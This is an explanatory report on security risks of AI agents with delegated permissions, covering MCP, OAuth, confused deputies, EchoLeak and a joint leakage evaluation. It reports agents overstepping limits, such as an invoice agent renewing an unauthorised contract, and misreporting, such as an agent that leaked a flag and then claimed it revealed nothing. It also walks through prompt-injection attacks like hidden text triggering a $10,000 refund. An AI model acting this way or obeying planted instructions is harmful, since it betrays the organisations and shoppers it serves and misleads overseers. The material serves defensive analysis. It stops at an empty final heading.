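# AI agents with delegated permissions: risks after deployment and the limits of pre-deployment evaluation

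## Deployed agents, their permissions and the tests made before release

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. A chatbot drafts an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mailbox can read the incoming message, look up the sender's order and send the reply itself. Companies use agents to handle support requests, write code, process invoices and manage cloud servers. For all of these tasks, the agent needs permission to use real systems.

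Deploying an agent usually involves several organisations. The developer makes the model, the vendor sells an agent product built on it, and the customer connects the product to its own mailboxes, records and payment systems. One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also sells agents, and a firm that builds its own agent on another company's model is both vendor and customer. Developers and vendors test before release with tools and data they choose themselves, and the customer later chooses the tools and data the agent will use in deployment.

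Agents with delegated permissions are now common in business. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 15% said their organisations had no agents in production (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). In a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier (Help Net Security, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026). Much of this data comes from security companies with products to sell, and respondents may differ on what counts as an agent, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

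### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. This software is also commonly called the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment.

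An invented example, used from here on, shows how the parts work together. A retailer buys a customer-support agent that reads incoming email, reads customer records and sends replies. The agent is also allowed to refund up to $200 by asking a second agent, the billing agent, which is itself allowed to refund up to $10,000. (The retailer is the "customer" as defined above, and the people who write to it are its shoppers.) One morning a shopper writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken.

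1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the retailer's standing instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, and the shopper's email.
2. The model reads the context and picks a tool. In practice it writes a short structured request, such as "find the order for this email address".
3. The harness runs the request. It attaches a credential, a key or token that the records system accepts as proof of authority.
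4. The result, here the shopper's order, goes back into the context, and the model reads everything again and picks the next step.

The model might request $60 from the billing agent on the second pass and send an apology on the third. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

The model chooses the action, and whether it succeeds depends on the credential. The records system checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, but it cannot check whether the lookup made sense for a broken kettle. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would probably have asked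 someone, and conventional software would have stopped because renewals fall outside its rules.

The harness does not by itself isolate the agent. The harness may run on a laptop, on the vendor's servers or across both, and OpenAI warns that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act on an outside system such as email or a customer database. Each pairing of an AI application with an outside service used to need its own code. Two Anthropic engineers designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace this custom code with one shared format, and the company open-sourced it in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares MCP to USB-C, which replaced a range of incompatible cables.

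In MCP, the host is the AI application, the client is the component inside it that holds the connection to a server, and the server is a program that presents an outside service to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) lets a server offer resources (data to read), prompts (ready-made templates) and tools (functions the model can call). In the retailer's case, the maker of the customer database might run an MCP server with one tool that finds a record and another that changes it. The harness fetches the list of tools and adds their names and descriptions to the context, and the model can then call either one.

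Anthropic's catalogue of connectors includes Stripe for payment data and HubSpot for customer relations, and the company advertises that each takes a few seconds to configure. A customer can now give an agent a new source of data or a new power to act in less time than it takes to read the vendor's test report. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. Automated builds inflate such counts, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

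MCP leaves much of the security to the developers who build on it. The 2025 specification instructs them to get a user's explicit consent before the agent invokes any tool, and to distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July 2026 revision changed how a server can interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. A database company might use this before a query that deletes data, but each server's developers decide whether it requests confirmation at all.

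### Where the agent's authority comes from

The agent gets the credential in step 3 either from a person who lends it their login or from an account of its own. In both cases the agent holds delegated permission, which is authority that a person, an organisation or another agent has given it to act on their behalf.

Users usually delegate access to their accounts through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your files. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lets an application obtain limited access either on behalf of the person who controls the data, with that person's approval, or on its own behalf. An early draft of the standard from the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, illustrates the first arrangement with a photo-printing service. A user wants to print pictures stored on a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing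 service her password, she logs in at a server the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a particular scope and duration of access.

A scope is a named permission. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses `files:read` and `files:write` as examples and describes how an agent's client obtains them. The client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and, if it follows the recommendation, specifies the scope needed. The client then opens a browser window where the user logs in and approves access, and the authorization server issues a token that the client attaches to every later request. If the agent tries to write a file with a token that only allows reading, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error, and the client can request a new token that covers the old scopes plus the missing one.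 If the first rejection doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. That list is meant to be minimal, but the server's operator writes it and may include more.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so all this applies only where builders have enabled it. Under the specification, servers that run locally and exchange messages directly with the client program are meant to skip OAuth and take credentials from the machine's environment. In practice, these can be whatever keys someone has already stored there.

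OAuth scopes are also coarse. They record what kind of operation the user allowed, but do not by themselves record what the user wanted done. A permission to send email lets the agent apologize to the shopper with the broken kettle, but it also lets the agent email the shopper's address to a stranger.

An agent with its own account doesn't need to borrow a person's permissions. The retailer could create an account called "support agent" that can only read orders. Or the head of support could set the agent up in an afternoon under her own login, which would let it open whatever she can open. This choice determines much of the agent's reach (what it can read, what it can do and where it can send information). It therefore affects the agent's blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place.

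Companies identify agents in several ways, often at once. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, Help Net Security reported, 52% of organisations used an application or workload identity, meaning an account for a piece of software, and 43% used a shared or generic service account. Another 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity, 31% let agents run under a human user's identity, and 12% did not know. Records from customers of Nudge Security, a company that sells tools for finding such agents, also show that agents often use the OAuth grant or key of the employee who set them up, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026). Among organisations with agents, the median had seven, and employees had built them inside project trackers, sales databases and automation tools, where a security team might not think to look.

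Standards for agent identity are still in draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and existing workload-identity standards to agents, without proposing a new protocol. Its contributors came from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a document of its own.

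### Prompt injection

The context in step 1 mixes text from people the retailer trusts with text from anyone who knows its email address. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no password, because the harness attaches the agent's own credential to the model's requests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They used a routine issue,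 a note of the kind users write to report bugs, to make an agent fetch information from private repositories and post it in public comments. An attacker could target the support agent by adding a line to the bottom of a complaint, in white text on a white background, that asks for the last ten customer records. Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, which helps, but OpenAI advises security teams to assume that retrieved text can steer the agent and to enforce limits where the model cannot bypass them.

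### Testing before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model or agent before release. For prompt injection, testers might build a mock mailbox, plant hostile instructions in some of the messages, let the agent process the mail and count how often it follows those instructions. Other evaluations measure whether the model can do dangerous things if asked, or whether it pursues a goal in ways its user would not want. The developer typically runs these evaluations on a near-final model in the weeks before launch. A vendor can run its own on the finished product, with its own harness and sample data. Some developers also give early access to outside testers, including government institutes such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems. CAISI staff have demonstrated how attackers can hijack agents.

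Third-party review is testing, audit or certification by a body other than the developer, vendor or customer. It overlaps with pre-deployment evaluation when an outside laboratory tests a model before launch. But it also includes audits of how a vendor stores passwords and screens its staff, and the auditor may never run the agent. OpenAI suggests that customers ask the suppliers of tools and services for past security audits before connecting them. The coverage of these audits varies greatly with the kind of review.

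In the invented case, suppose everyone did their part. The developer tested the model with simulated tools and found that it obeyed planted instructions in 1 trial out of 100. The vendor tested the support product on a demonstration mailbox with made-up shoppers, and an outside firm audited the vendor. The retailer then connected the product to its real inbox and customer database, chose a credential for each, and connected the billing agent, which neither the developer nor the vendor had seen. The agent's configuration consists of these connections and credentials, together with the model version, the harness, the instructions and the tools. This configuration did not exist when the developer and the vendor ran their tests.

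The 1 in 100 success rate is still useful because it suggests that the model resists crude attacks most of the time. The one successful email in a hundred did no harm in the demonstration mailbox, but at the retailer it might reach an agent that can pay out $10,000. A rule in the billing agent's software may keep refunds under $200, or the only limit may be an instruction to the support agent. The developer's test could not have distinguished between these two setups.

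Public bodies still treat how to assess agents as an open question. In January 2026 NIST asked industry how to assess the security of a particular agent system, and what documentation from a model's developer would help the firms that build on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies wrote that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment, and advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A support agent that reads customer records and moves money already goes beyond that advice, though it is a fairly modest product by current standards. The retailer, like anyone else who connects an agent that somebody else tested, therefore needs to know which test results still hold once the customer has made those choices.

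## How permissions and data access determine the possible harm

The expected harm from one agent task is a sum over everything the agent could do. For each action the configuration allows, multiply the probability that the agent takes it by the loss it would cause, then add the results:

**H = Σ p(a) × L(a)**

H is the expected harm, p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a during the task, and L(a) is the loss if it does. The sum covers every action that the configuration allows, where an action is a tool call with specific arguments. Sending a shopper an apology and leaking her address to a stranger fall under the same OAuth scope, but they are separate actions in the sum, and the apology normally adds nothing to the expected harm.

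*CASEL* (2026), a proposed method for deciding how to handle each of an agent's tool calls, scores each call in the same way, multiplying the probability that it is wrong by the consequence if it is. Adding the scores gives the average harm for a whole task, even when one mistake makes the next more likely, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. But the average doesn't show whether losses happen close together. A wording that causes the support agent to make a mistake once will probably do so again the same night, and a retailer that can absorb one $10,000 loss a year may not survive forty in one night.

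The table calculates the sum for one email to the retailer's support agent. All the figures are invented, including the assumptions that one email in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and that the agent obeys 1 in 100 of those, as in the developer's test. The last two columns compare a $200 refund limit enforced by the billing agent's software with the same limit written only in the support agent's instructions, which means the full $10,000 could still be lost.

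| Harmful action | Chance per email | Expected harm, limit enforced by software | Expected harm, limit only in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $60 without good reason | 1 in 500 | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| Obeys a planted instruction to request the largest possible refund | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 cents | 10 cents |
| Emails one shopper's details to another (a loss of $500) | 1 in 10,000 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
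| Total | | 17.2 cents | 27 cents |

At 1,000 emails a day, the retailer would expect to lose $172 a day in the first setup and $270 in the second, even though the model and its test result are the same. The second figure is probably too low, because a larger possible payout attracts more attacks. If news of a $10,000 payout raised the share of hostile emails from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, planted instructions alone would cost the retailer $2 per email, or $2,000 a day.

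### What the customer's choices change

Each connector adds to the actions an agent can take. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, attributes an agent's tendency to misbehave to the underlying model, but whether that tendency leads to harm depends on the agent's tools. A model that sometimes tries to delete files to tidy up can do so only if it has a tool that deletes files. In the incidents the study discusses, agents had tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, running code and changing databases.

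The customer also changes the probabilities by deciding who can write to the agent and how long it works before anyone checks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a formula from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the share the bank would lose times the amount outstanding. In place of the chance of default, it uses a hazard, a small chance of a harmful action at each step. At a constant 0.1% per step, a 20-step task has a 2.0% chance of at least one harmful action, and a 40-step task has a 3.9% chance. With a constant hazard, the risk grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps, so the paper's claim that it grows faster holds only if the hazard rises during the task.

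The same action can also cause different amounts of harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in risky situations, separates the content of an action from its scale, the vulnerability of the people it harms, and the number of other systems that depend on what it affects. Leaking a password to one person has the same content as leaking it to a thousand, but a smaller scale. A misdirected order confirmation is embarrassing for a kettle retailer, but one from an online pharmacy could reveal that someone takes HIV medication.

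Some losses are also recoverable. The banking-style formula multiplies the size of the harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the retailer notices half of its mistaken $200 refunds in time and gets the money back in 80% of those cases, ψ is 0.4 and the expected loss per mistake falls to $120. For a customer record sent to a stranger, the chance of repair is close to zero, so better detection hardly reduces the loss.

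### Reach, blast radius and completed effects

OpenAI's August 2026 guide has three terms for comparing deployments without having to estimate every probability:

- The **reachable surface**, or reach, corresponds to the list of actions in the formula before any controls apply.
- The **effective blast radius**, or simply blast radius, is the harm that the enforced controls still leave possible.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

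The support agent's reachable surface includes every record in the customer database, every email address and the billing agent. A software limit on refunds reduces its blast radius, but an instruction to stay under $200 does not, because nothing enforces the instruction. The maximum completed effect is easy to underestimate because a limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. With a limit of $200 per refund, an agent that can issue fifty refunds without approval can pay out $10,000.

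Academic papers often use "blast radius" for something closer to OpenAI's reachable surface. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, cites work that defines it as the set of all resources a program can reach in a graph of permissions. The banking-style paper counts the records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope and adjusts for dormant permissions that an attacker could activate. Both measures are easier to calculate than OpenAI's blast radius because a customer can get them from its access settings, but they can overstate the danger where good controls exist.

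OpenAI illustrates the terms with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person must approve each reply before the agent sends it, but this approval limits only the sending. The agent has already read the sensitive records, and they could still leak through another permitted route.

Giving an agent permission to read data can lead to a disclosure that cannot be undone, even though it may look safe to the customer because reading changes nothing in the database. Once a record is in the agent's context, any later tool call can send it elsewhere. The record may also leave the customer's network without a tool call, because a harness on the customer's own machine may still send the data it retrieves to a remote model.

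### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent can cause harm with permissions that everyone agrees it should have. This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and the operating system let it write files there so that it could keep statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging notes overwrote the billing records.

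The compiler had used its own permission to write to a file that the user had named. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in SYSX, and had no way to specify which one it was using. In this arrangement, now known as ambient authority, a program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the requester's identity, with no information about whose purpose the request serves.

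Hardy went through the checks a programmer might add to the compiler and rejected each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory had not existed when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The code was correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission, so a careful test before then would have correctly passed it.

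An agent that reads untrusted text is in the compiler's position. At the retailer, the hidden request for ten customer records would go through as follows:

1. A stranger with no login for the customer database emails the request to the retailer.
2. The model reads her email alongside the retailer's instructions and asks for the records.
3. The harness attaches the retailer's credential, and the database checks that it covers reading records and returns them.
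4. The model writes a reply containing the records, and the harness sends it with the retailer's email credential.

As with the billing file, the stranger made the request, and the retailer had granted the permissions needed to carry it out. The database and the mail server both performed their checks correctly.

Agents differ from the compiler in ways that mostly make the problem worse. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging notes, so a programmer could find where the wrong authority came in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, that authority passes through people, software and other agents, and that the hostile request is buried in an email or document. A programmer cannot look up the faulty line, because the model generates each decision anew from everything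 in its context.

Researchers use the term "confused deputy" for two related situations. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it means an agent that uses its own permission to fetch something for a logged-in user who lacks that permission. For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database might get everyone's salary by asking an agent that can. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an agent redirected by injected content towards an attacker's goal. Having the agent act with the employee's own permissions would solve the salary case, but it does much less against injected content, since those permissions may include access to everything the attacker wants.

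In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) ran a small experiment on the authority an agent gets from its environment. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded by newer models, and could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start software pipelines. In one scenario, the environment held secret keys that any command could read, and the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the keys, the agent leaked nothing in ten runs and still completed the task every time. In another scenario, files in the code repository contained planted instructions, and filtering the content only reduced failures from nine runs in ten to five.

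The samples are tiny. An agent that failed a quarter of the time would still complete ten runs without a failure about once in eighteen tries. Goel built the scenarios to show that the problem exists, and the percentages are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real deployments. The comparison between the two setups is more informative, because the leak rate fell from 100% to zero while the model and the task stayed the same.

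### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Customers rarely grant an agent one dangerous permission. More often they grant several reasonable ones that become dangerous in combination. The best-known version of this point comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison is a software developer and blogger who coined the term "prompt injection". He identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

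- the agent has access to private data
- the agent reads content that an attacker could have written
- the agent has some way to send information out.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing to steal, one that reads only trusted text gives the attacker no way to influence it, and one with no outbound channel cannot send out what it finds. The support agent meets all three conditions because its job requires it to read strangers' emails, look up their orders and write back.

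Willison argued that vendors cannot protect customers who assemble their own tools. When researchers reported this kind of attack on a finished product, the vendor usually closed the outbound channel. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and no single vendor sees the combination. Even one connector can be enough, as Willison pointed out that GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions by itself.

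He also dismissed products that claim to block 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If the support agent obeys 1 planted instruction in 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. Assuming independence may overstate that chance, since an agent that resists one wording may resist similar ones. But attackers learn from their failures, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

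Avoiding the combination of these three conditions protects a customer only against data theft. An agent with no outbound channel can still follow a planted instruction to wipe a database, and an agent with no access to private data can still spend money.

A customer deploying an agent can count the paths through which private data could leak. Suppose a retailer's support agent has three private sources: the mailbox, the customer database and the order history. It also has two outbound channels: its email replies, and a free-text note on each refund that the billing agent prints on the shopper's receipt. Data from any source can leak through either channel, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 paths. The retailer then connects a folder of supplier contracts so that the agent can answer questions about warranties, and a delivery company's message system so that it can chase parcels. Each connection is sensible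 on its own, but together they double the number of paths to 4 × 3 = 12.

A new source adds one path for every outbound channel, and a new channel adds one for every source. The retailer can use the count to see how many combinations to examine, but it doesn't measure how likely each leak is or how much harm it would do. The count is also a minimum, because it includes only the channels somebody has noticed. The path from the customer database to email probably matters more than the other eleven. If the vendor's demonstration used a mailbox and email replies, it tested one of the twelve paths.

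### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Aim Security, an AI security company, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot could draw on an organisation's emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In the threat model in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Copilot could read whatever the employee using it could read. The attacker had no login and no access to Copilot, and could only send the employee an email.

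The EchoLeak attack began with an email to an employee that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of a guide to onboarding new staff. The employee did not have to open the email. When he later asked Copilot about onboarding, Copilot retrieved the email as relevant and followed the instructions. It put sensitive details from its context into a link to outside content. The employee's program automatically loaded that content to display the answer, and the details went out with the request. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim never clicks on anything.

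The attack got past Microsoft's filters against planted instructions and outside links, but every component worked within its permissions. The mail system was allowed to deliver email from strangers, Copilot to read the employee's mailbox and files, and the employee's program to load content through Microsoft's services. Limiting Copilot to the employee's permissions did not help, because the employee was allowed to see the data the attacker wanted.

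The case also shows how a count of paths can miss one. Copilot could not send emails by itself, as Reddy and Gujral note, but the way the program displayed an answer provided an outbound channel. A customer who looked for outbound channels in its list of tools might have found none and concluded that there were no paths.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to The Decoder, the company said the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak shows what researchers could do to a finished product but is not a known case of theft. Goldman (2025), in *Fortune*, called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral go further and call it the first known case of prompt injection that took data out of a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with Willison's (2025) note on the case,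 which describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

The flaw affected every organisation that used Copilot until Microsoft fixed it, and customers could not have fixed it themselves. But the possible loss depended on what the targeted employee could access. An email attack on a new intern could have reached the staff handbook and a few project folders, while the same email to the finance director could have reached unpublished accounts.

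### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak data without being attacked. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which deals with agents that damage the organisation that deployed them, separates harm the agent causes directly from harm an adversary causes by manipulating the agent. Most security research on agents has concentrated on prompt injection, which belongs to the second kind.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a joint test of the first kind, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as welcoming new employees, booking a flight and handling a refund. Each institute designed six of the tasks and ran all 12. The agents used MCP connectors to reach mailboxes, databases, calendars and code repositories. Most of these were realistic copies on local machines. The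 testers left irrelevant and sensitive files in place, as they would be in a real company, so the agent had to decide what to open and what to share.

The institutes looked for five types of failure:

- **Data awareness:** the agent doesn't recognise that something is sensitive, such as a password in a handover file.
- **Audience awareness:** it tells the wrong people, for instance by sending internal notes to an outside company.
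- **Policy compliance:** it breaks an explicit rule on handling or sharing data.
- **Data minimisation:** it retrieves or reveals more than the task requires.
- **Access-boundary awareness:** it opens records or systems that have nothing to do with the task.

The testers anonymised the three models. A and B were large models that their developers offer only as a service, and C was a large model with published weights. Each model attempted each task ten times at each institute, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the human user and graded the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, covering correctness and safe handling of data. The table gives the share of scored runs in which the agent failed at least one safety criterion.

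| Tasks and tester | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | 48% | 0% | 45% |
| Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | 43% | 2% | 53% |
| Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | 54% | 40% | 63% |
| Korea's tasks, run by Korea | 60% | 47% | 62% |

In total, the agents failed 287 of 678 scored runs, or 42%. Another 42 runs were not scored because they either hit a length limit or never reached a point where a safety criterion applied. The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, so in a typical failed run, the agent missed one or two criteria and met several others.

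Success at the task was no guide to safety. In one of Singapore's tasks a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not reveal. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, and not one of those runs was fully safe. Model B met every safety criterion on the same task. (The testers had told the simulated customer to be pushy, so "benign" is a slightly generous description of this task.)

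In the refund task, the customer's record carried an internal warning flag, and company policy required the agent to pass the case to a supervisor without mentioning the flag. In one run, the agent wrote in its private reasoning that it must not reveal the flag, but then sent the customer a message that included the flag and the notes behind it. It finished by reporting that it had revealed nothing, so a retailer that relied on the agent's summary would have recorded the run as a success.

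Agents did well with obviously secret data, such as passwords and keys. They made mistakes more often when the data's sensitivity depended on who would read it, as when they turned internal support tickets into a public help page. A few leaks would have come from simple error. In some of the onboarding runs, the agent guessed a colleague's email address instead of looking it up, and it guessed wrong at least eight times. In a real company, the message would have gone to any stranger who owned that address.

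The rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak data in ordinary use, because the institutes placed sensitive material in the path of every task. The rates also weight every lapse equally, so disclosing a supplier's price counts as much as publishing an access token. The study estimates the formula's probabilities for some harmful actions, but customers have to estimate the losses themselves. The grading seems sound, since people who rechecked a tenth of the runs agreed with the grading model on 99% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 96% in Korea's.

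The two institutes got different results, although they had agreed on the tasks and used the same three models. On Singapore's tasks, 58% of model B's runs were both fully correct and fully safe in Singapore's setup, compared with 35% in Korea's. The institutes had built their harnesses and tool environments separately, and they could not make the scores match despite trying.

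## How authority passes from one agent to another

An agent that can't finish a task alone can ask another agent to do part of it. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which the authority for an action passes. In the case of a refund, the retailer authorises the support agent, the support agent asks the billing agent for the refund, and the billing agent moves the money. Each handover carries instructions, usually some data and sometimes a credential. It often leaves out who made the original request, why, and within what limits, so the receiving agent may not know which limits to follow.

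### Three forms of delegation

**Starting a sub-agent.** Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can split a large job by starting temporary sub-agents. The main agent, or orchestrator, writes a brief for the sub-agent, which works with some or all of the orchestrator's tools and credentials and sends back a report. This handover can hide where the text in the brief came from. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that the harness places the brief in the sub-agent's context as a message from the user, which models are trained to rank above text from files. If an attacker uses a file to get the orchestrator to copy a sentence into the brief, the sub-agent receives that sentence with a user's authority.

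**Asking a peer in the same organisation.** A peer is a separate agent with its own job and account, and often more authority than the agent that calls it. The caller sends a request and perhaps some data, but usually no credential, because the peer has its own. The original user's identity and permissions can easily be lost at this point.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a project by Microsoft and university researchers, tested ten models in simulated office workflows. An assistant passed a user's question to a specialist agent, which could open records that the user was not allowed to see. Restricted information reached the user in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a channel for asking what the user was allowed to see, but it never asked. In the personnel scenario, the agents never disclosed anyone's pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs. The models may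 recognise a salary as secret more readily than a rating.

The researchers then changed the workflow so that the request included the user's verified permissions. In 20 new runs, the specialist answered the question every time and disclosed nothing it shouldn't have. The researchers retested only one model, but the fix should depend little on the model because software now supplies the information that the specialist had failed to request.

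**Calling another company's agent.** The support agent might ask a delivery company's agent to find a missing parcel. It would send the request, the shopper's name and address, and perhaps a token for the retailer's account. The retailer then can't see what happens to them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that the second company may pass part of the work to a third. The first company has no contract with the third, and the second may not want to reveal its supplier. The other company's agent may also be hostile from the start. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that an organisation can trust its agent in a single-agent system, but that third-party agents in a larger system may run on instructions written by an attacker.

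In all three cases, the lost information also makes mistakes hard to investigate. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, describes a log that records only that a service account opened sensitive data, so the security team can't tell from it who authorised the access or why. *Delegation Without Trust* would require every agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person.

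### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that authority can only stay the same or shrink each time one party passes it to another. The receiver's authority for a task should lie within the overlap, or intersection, of the sender's authority and what the task needs:

**receiver's authority ⊆ sender's authority ∩ what the task needs**

If every handover follows this rule, the last agent in a chain of any length cannot have more authority for the task than the person who started it.

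*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) sets out delegation rules that software can check. Each grant specifies a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many further delegations are allowed. A new grant must stay within its parent's limits on the first four and allow fewer further delegations, so every chain eventually ends. In the paper's example, an orchestrator that summarises a confidential contract hands the formatting to a worker. The orchestrator may send text to the user and to an internal destination, but the worker may send it only to the user. If hidden text in the contract leads the orchestrator to request a worker that can also send data to an outside address, the software rejects the request.

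Alternatively, the receiver can check only its own rights. The billing agent gets a request, confirms that it is itself allowed to make the payment, and pays. This is simple to build and works well when every caller is as trusted as the receiver. When a less trusted agent can call a more powerful one, the receiver becomes a confused deputy, which means the caller can use the receiver's rights to do things the caller isn't allowed to do.

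*CAPMAS* (2026), a proposed design for delegation between agents, uses a stricter version of the intersection rule, in which an action may use only the privileges that every participant in the chain holds. Taken literally, this would stop the retailer's refunds, because the support agent has no access to the payment system. The retailer needs to define the support agent's permission as "refunds of up to $200, through the billing agent". The support agent can then pass on refund authority that it cannot use by itself.

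### A $10,000 refund from a $200 permission

Suppose the billing agent checks only its own limit. A shopper emails about a broken $60 kettle and includes a hidden line asking for a $10,000 refund.

1. The support agent reads the email, obeys the hidden line and asks the billing agent to refund $10,000. The retailer has told the support agent to stay under $200, but this limit is only a sentence in its instructions. The software lets it send the billing agent any message.
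2. The billing agent's software compares $10,000 with the billing agent's own limit, which is also $10,000, and allows the payment.
3. The payment system checks the billing agent's credential, which is valid, and sends the money.

The support agent broke an instruction, but neither agent exceeded a permission that the software enforced. The support agent was allowed to message the billing agent, and the billing agent was allowed to pay $10,000. An audit of either agent's access settings alone would have found nothing wrong. The same thing could happen without an attacker if the support agent misread $60.00 as $6,000.

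The largest possible payment depends on what the billing agent's software checks:

| Check before paying | Largest refund for the kettle |
|---|---|
| The billing agent's own limit | $10,000 |
| The billing agent's limit and the support agent's limit | $200 |
| Both limits and the price of the item | $60 |

To enforce the $200 limit, the billing software must identify the calling agent and look up its limit in a place the calling model cannot edit. If the billing agent accepts a claim in the message that the caller has authority for $10,000, the attacker can include that claim in her hidden text. To enforce the $60 limit, the billing software must also read the price from the order records.

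Working out what permissions a task needs is usually harder than working out what the sender is allowed to do. A request to refund a kettle has an obvious upper limit, but a request to "sort out this shopper's complaint" doesn't. *CAPMAS* notes that tokens that enforce attenuation can stop authority from growing, but cannot determine which privileges a request in ordinary language warrants. Somebody has to write a policy that specifies those privileges, or a model has to guess them.

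### Agent discovery in ServiceNow's Now Assist

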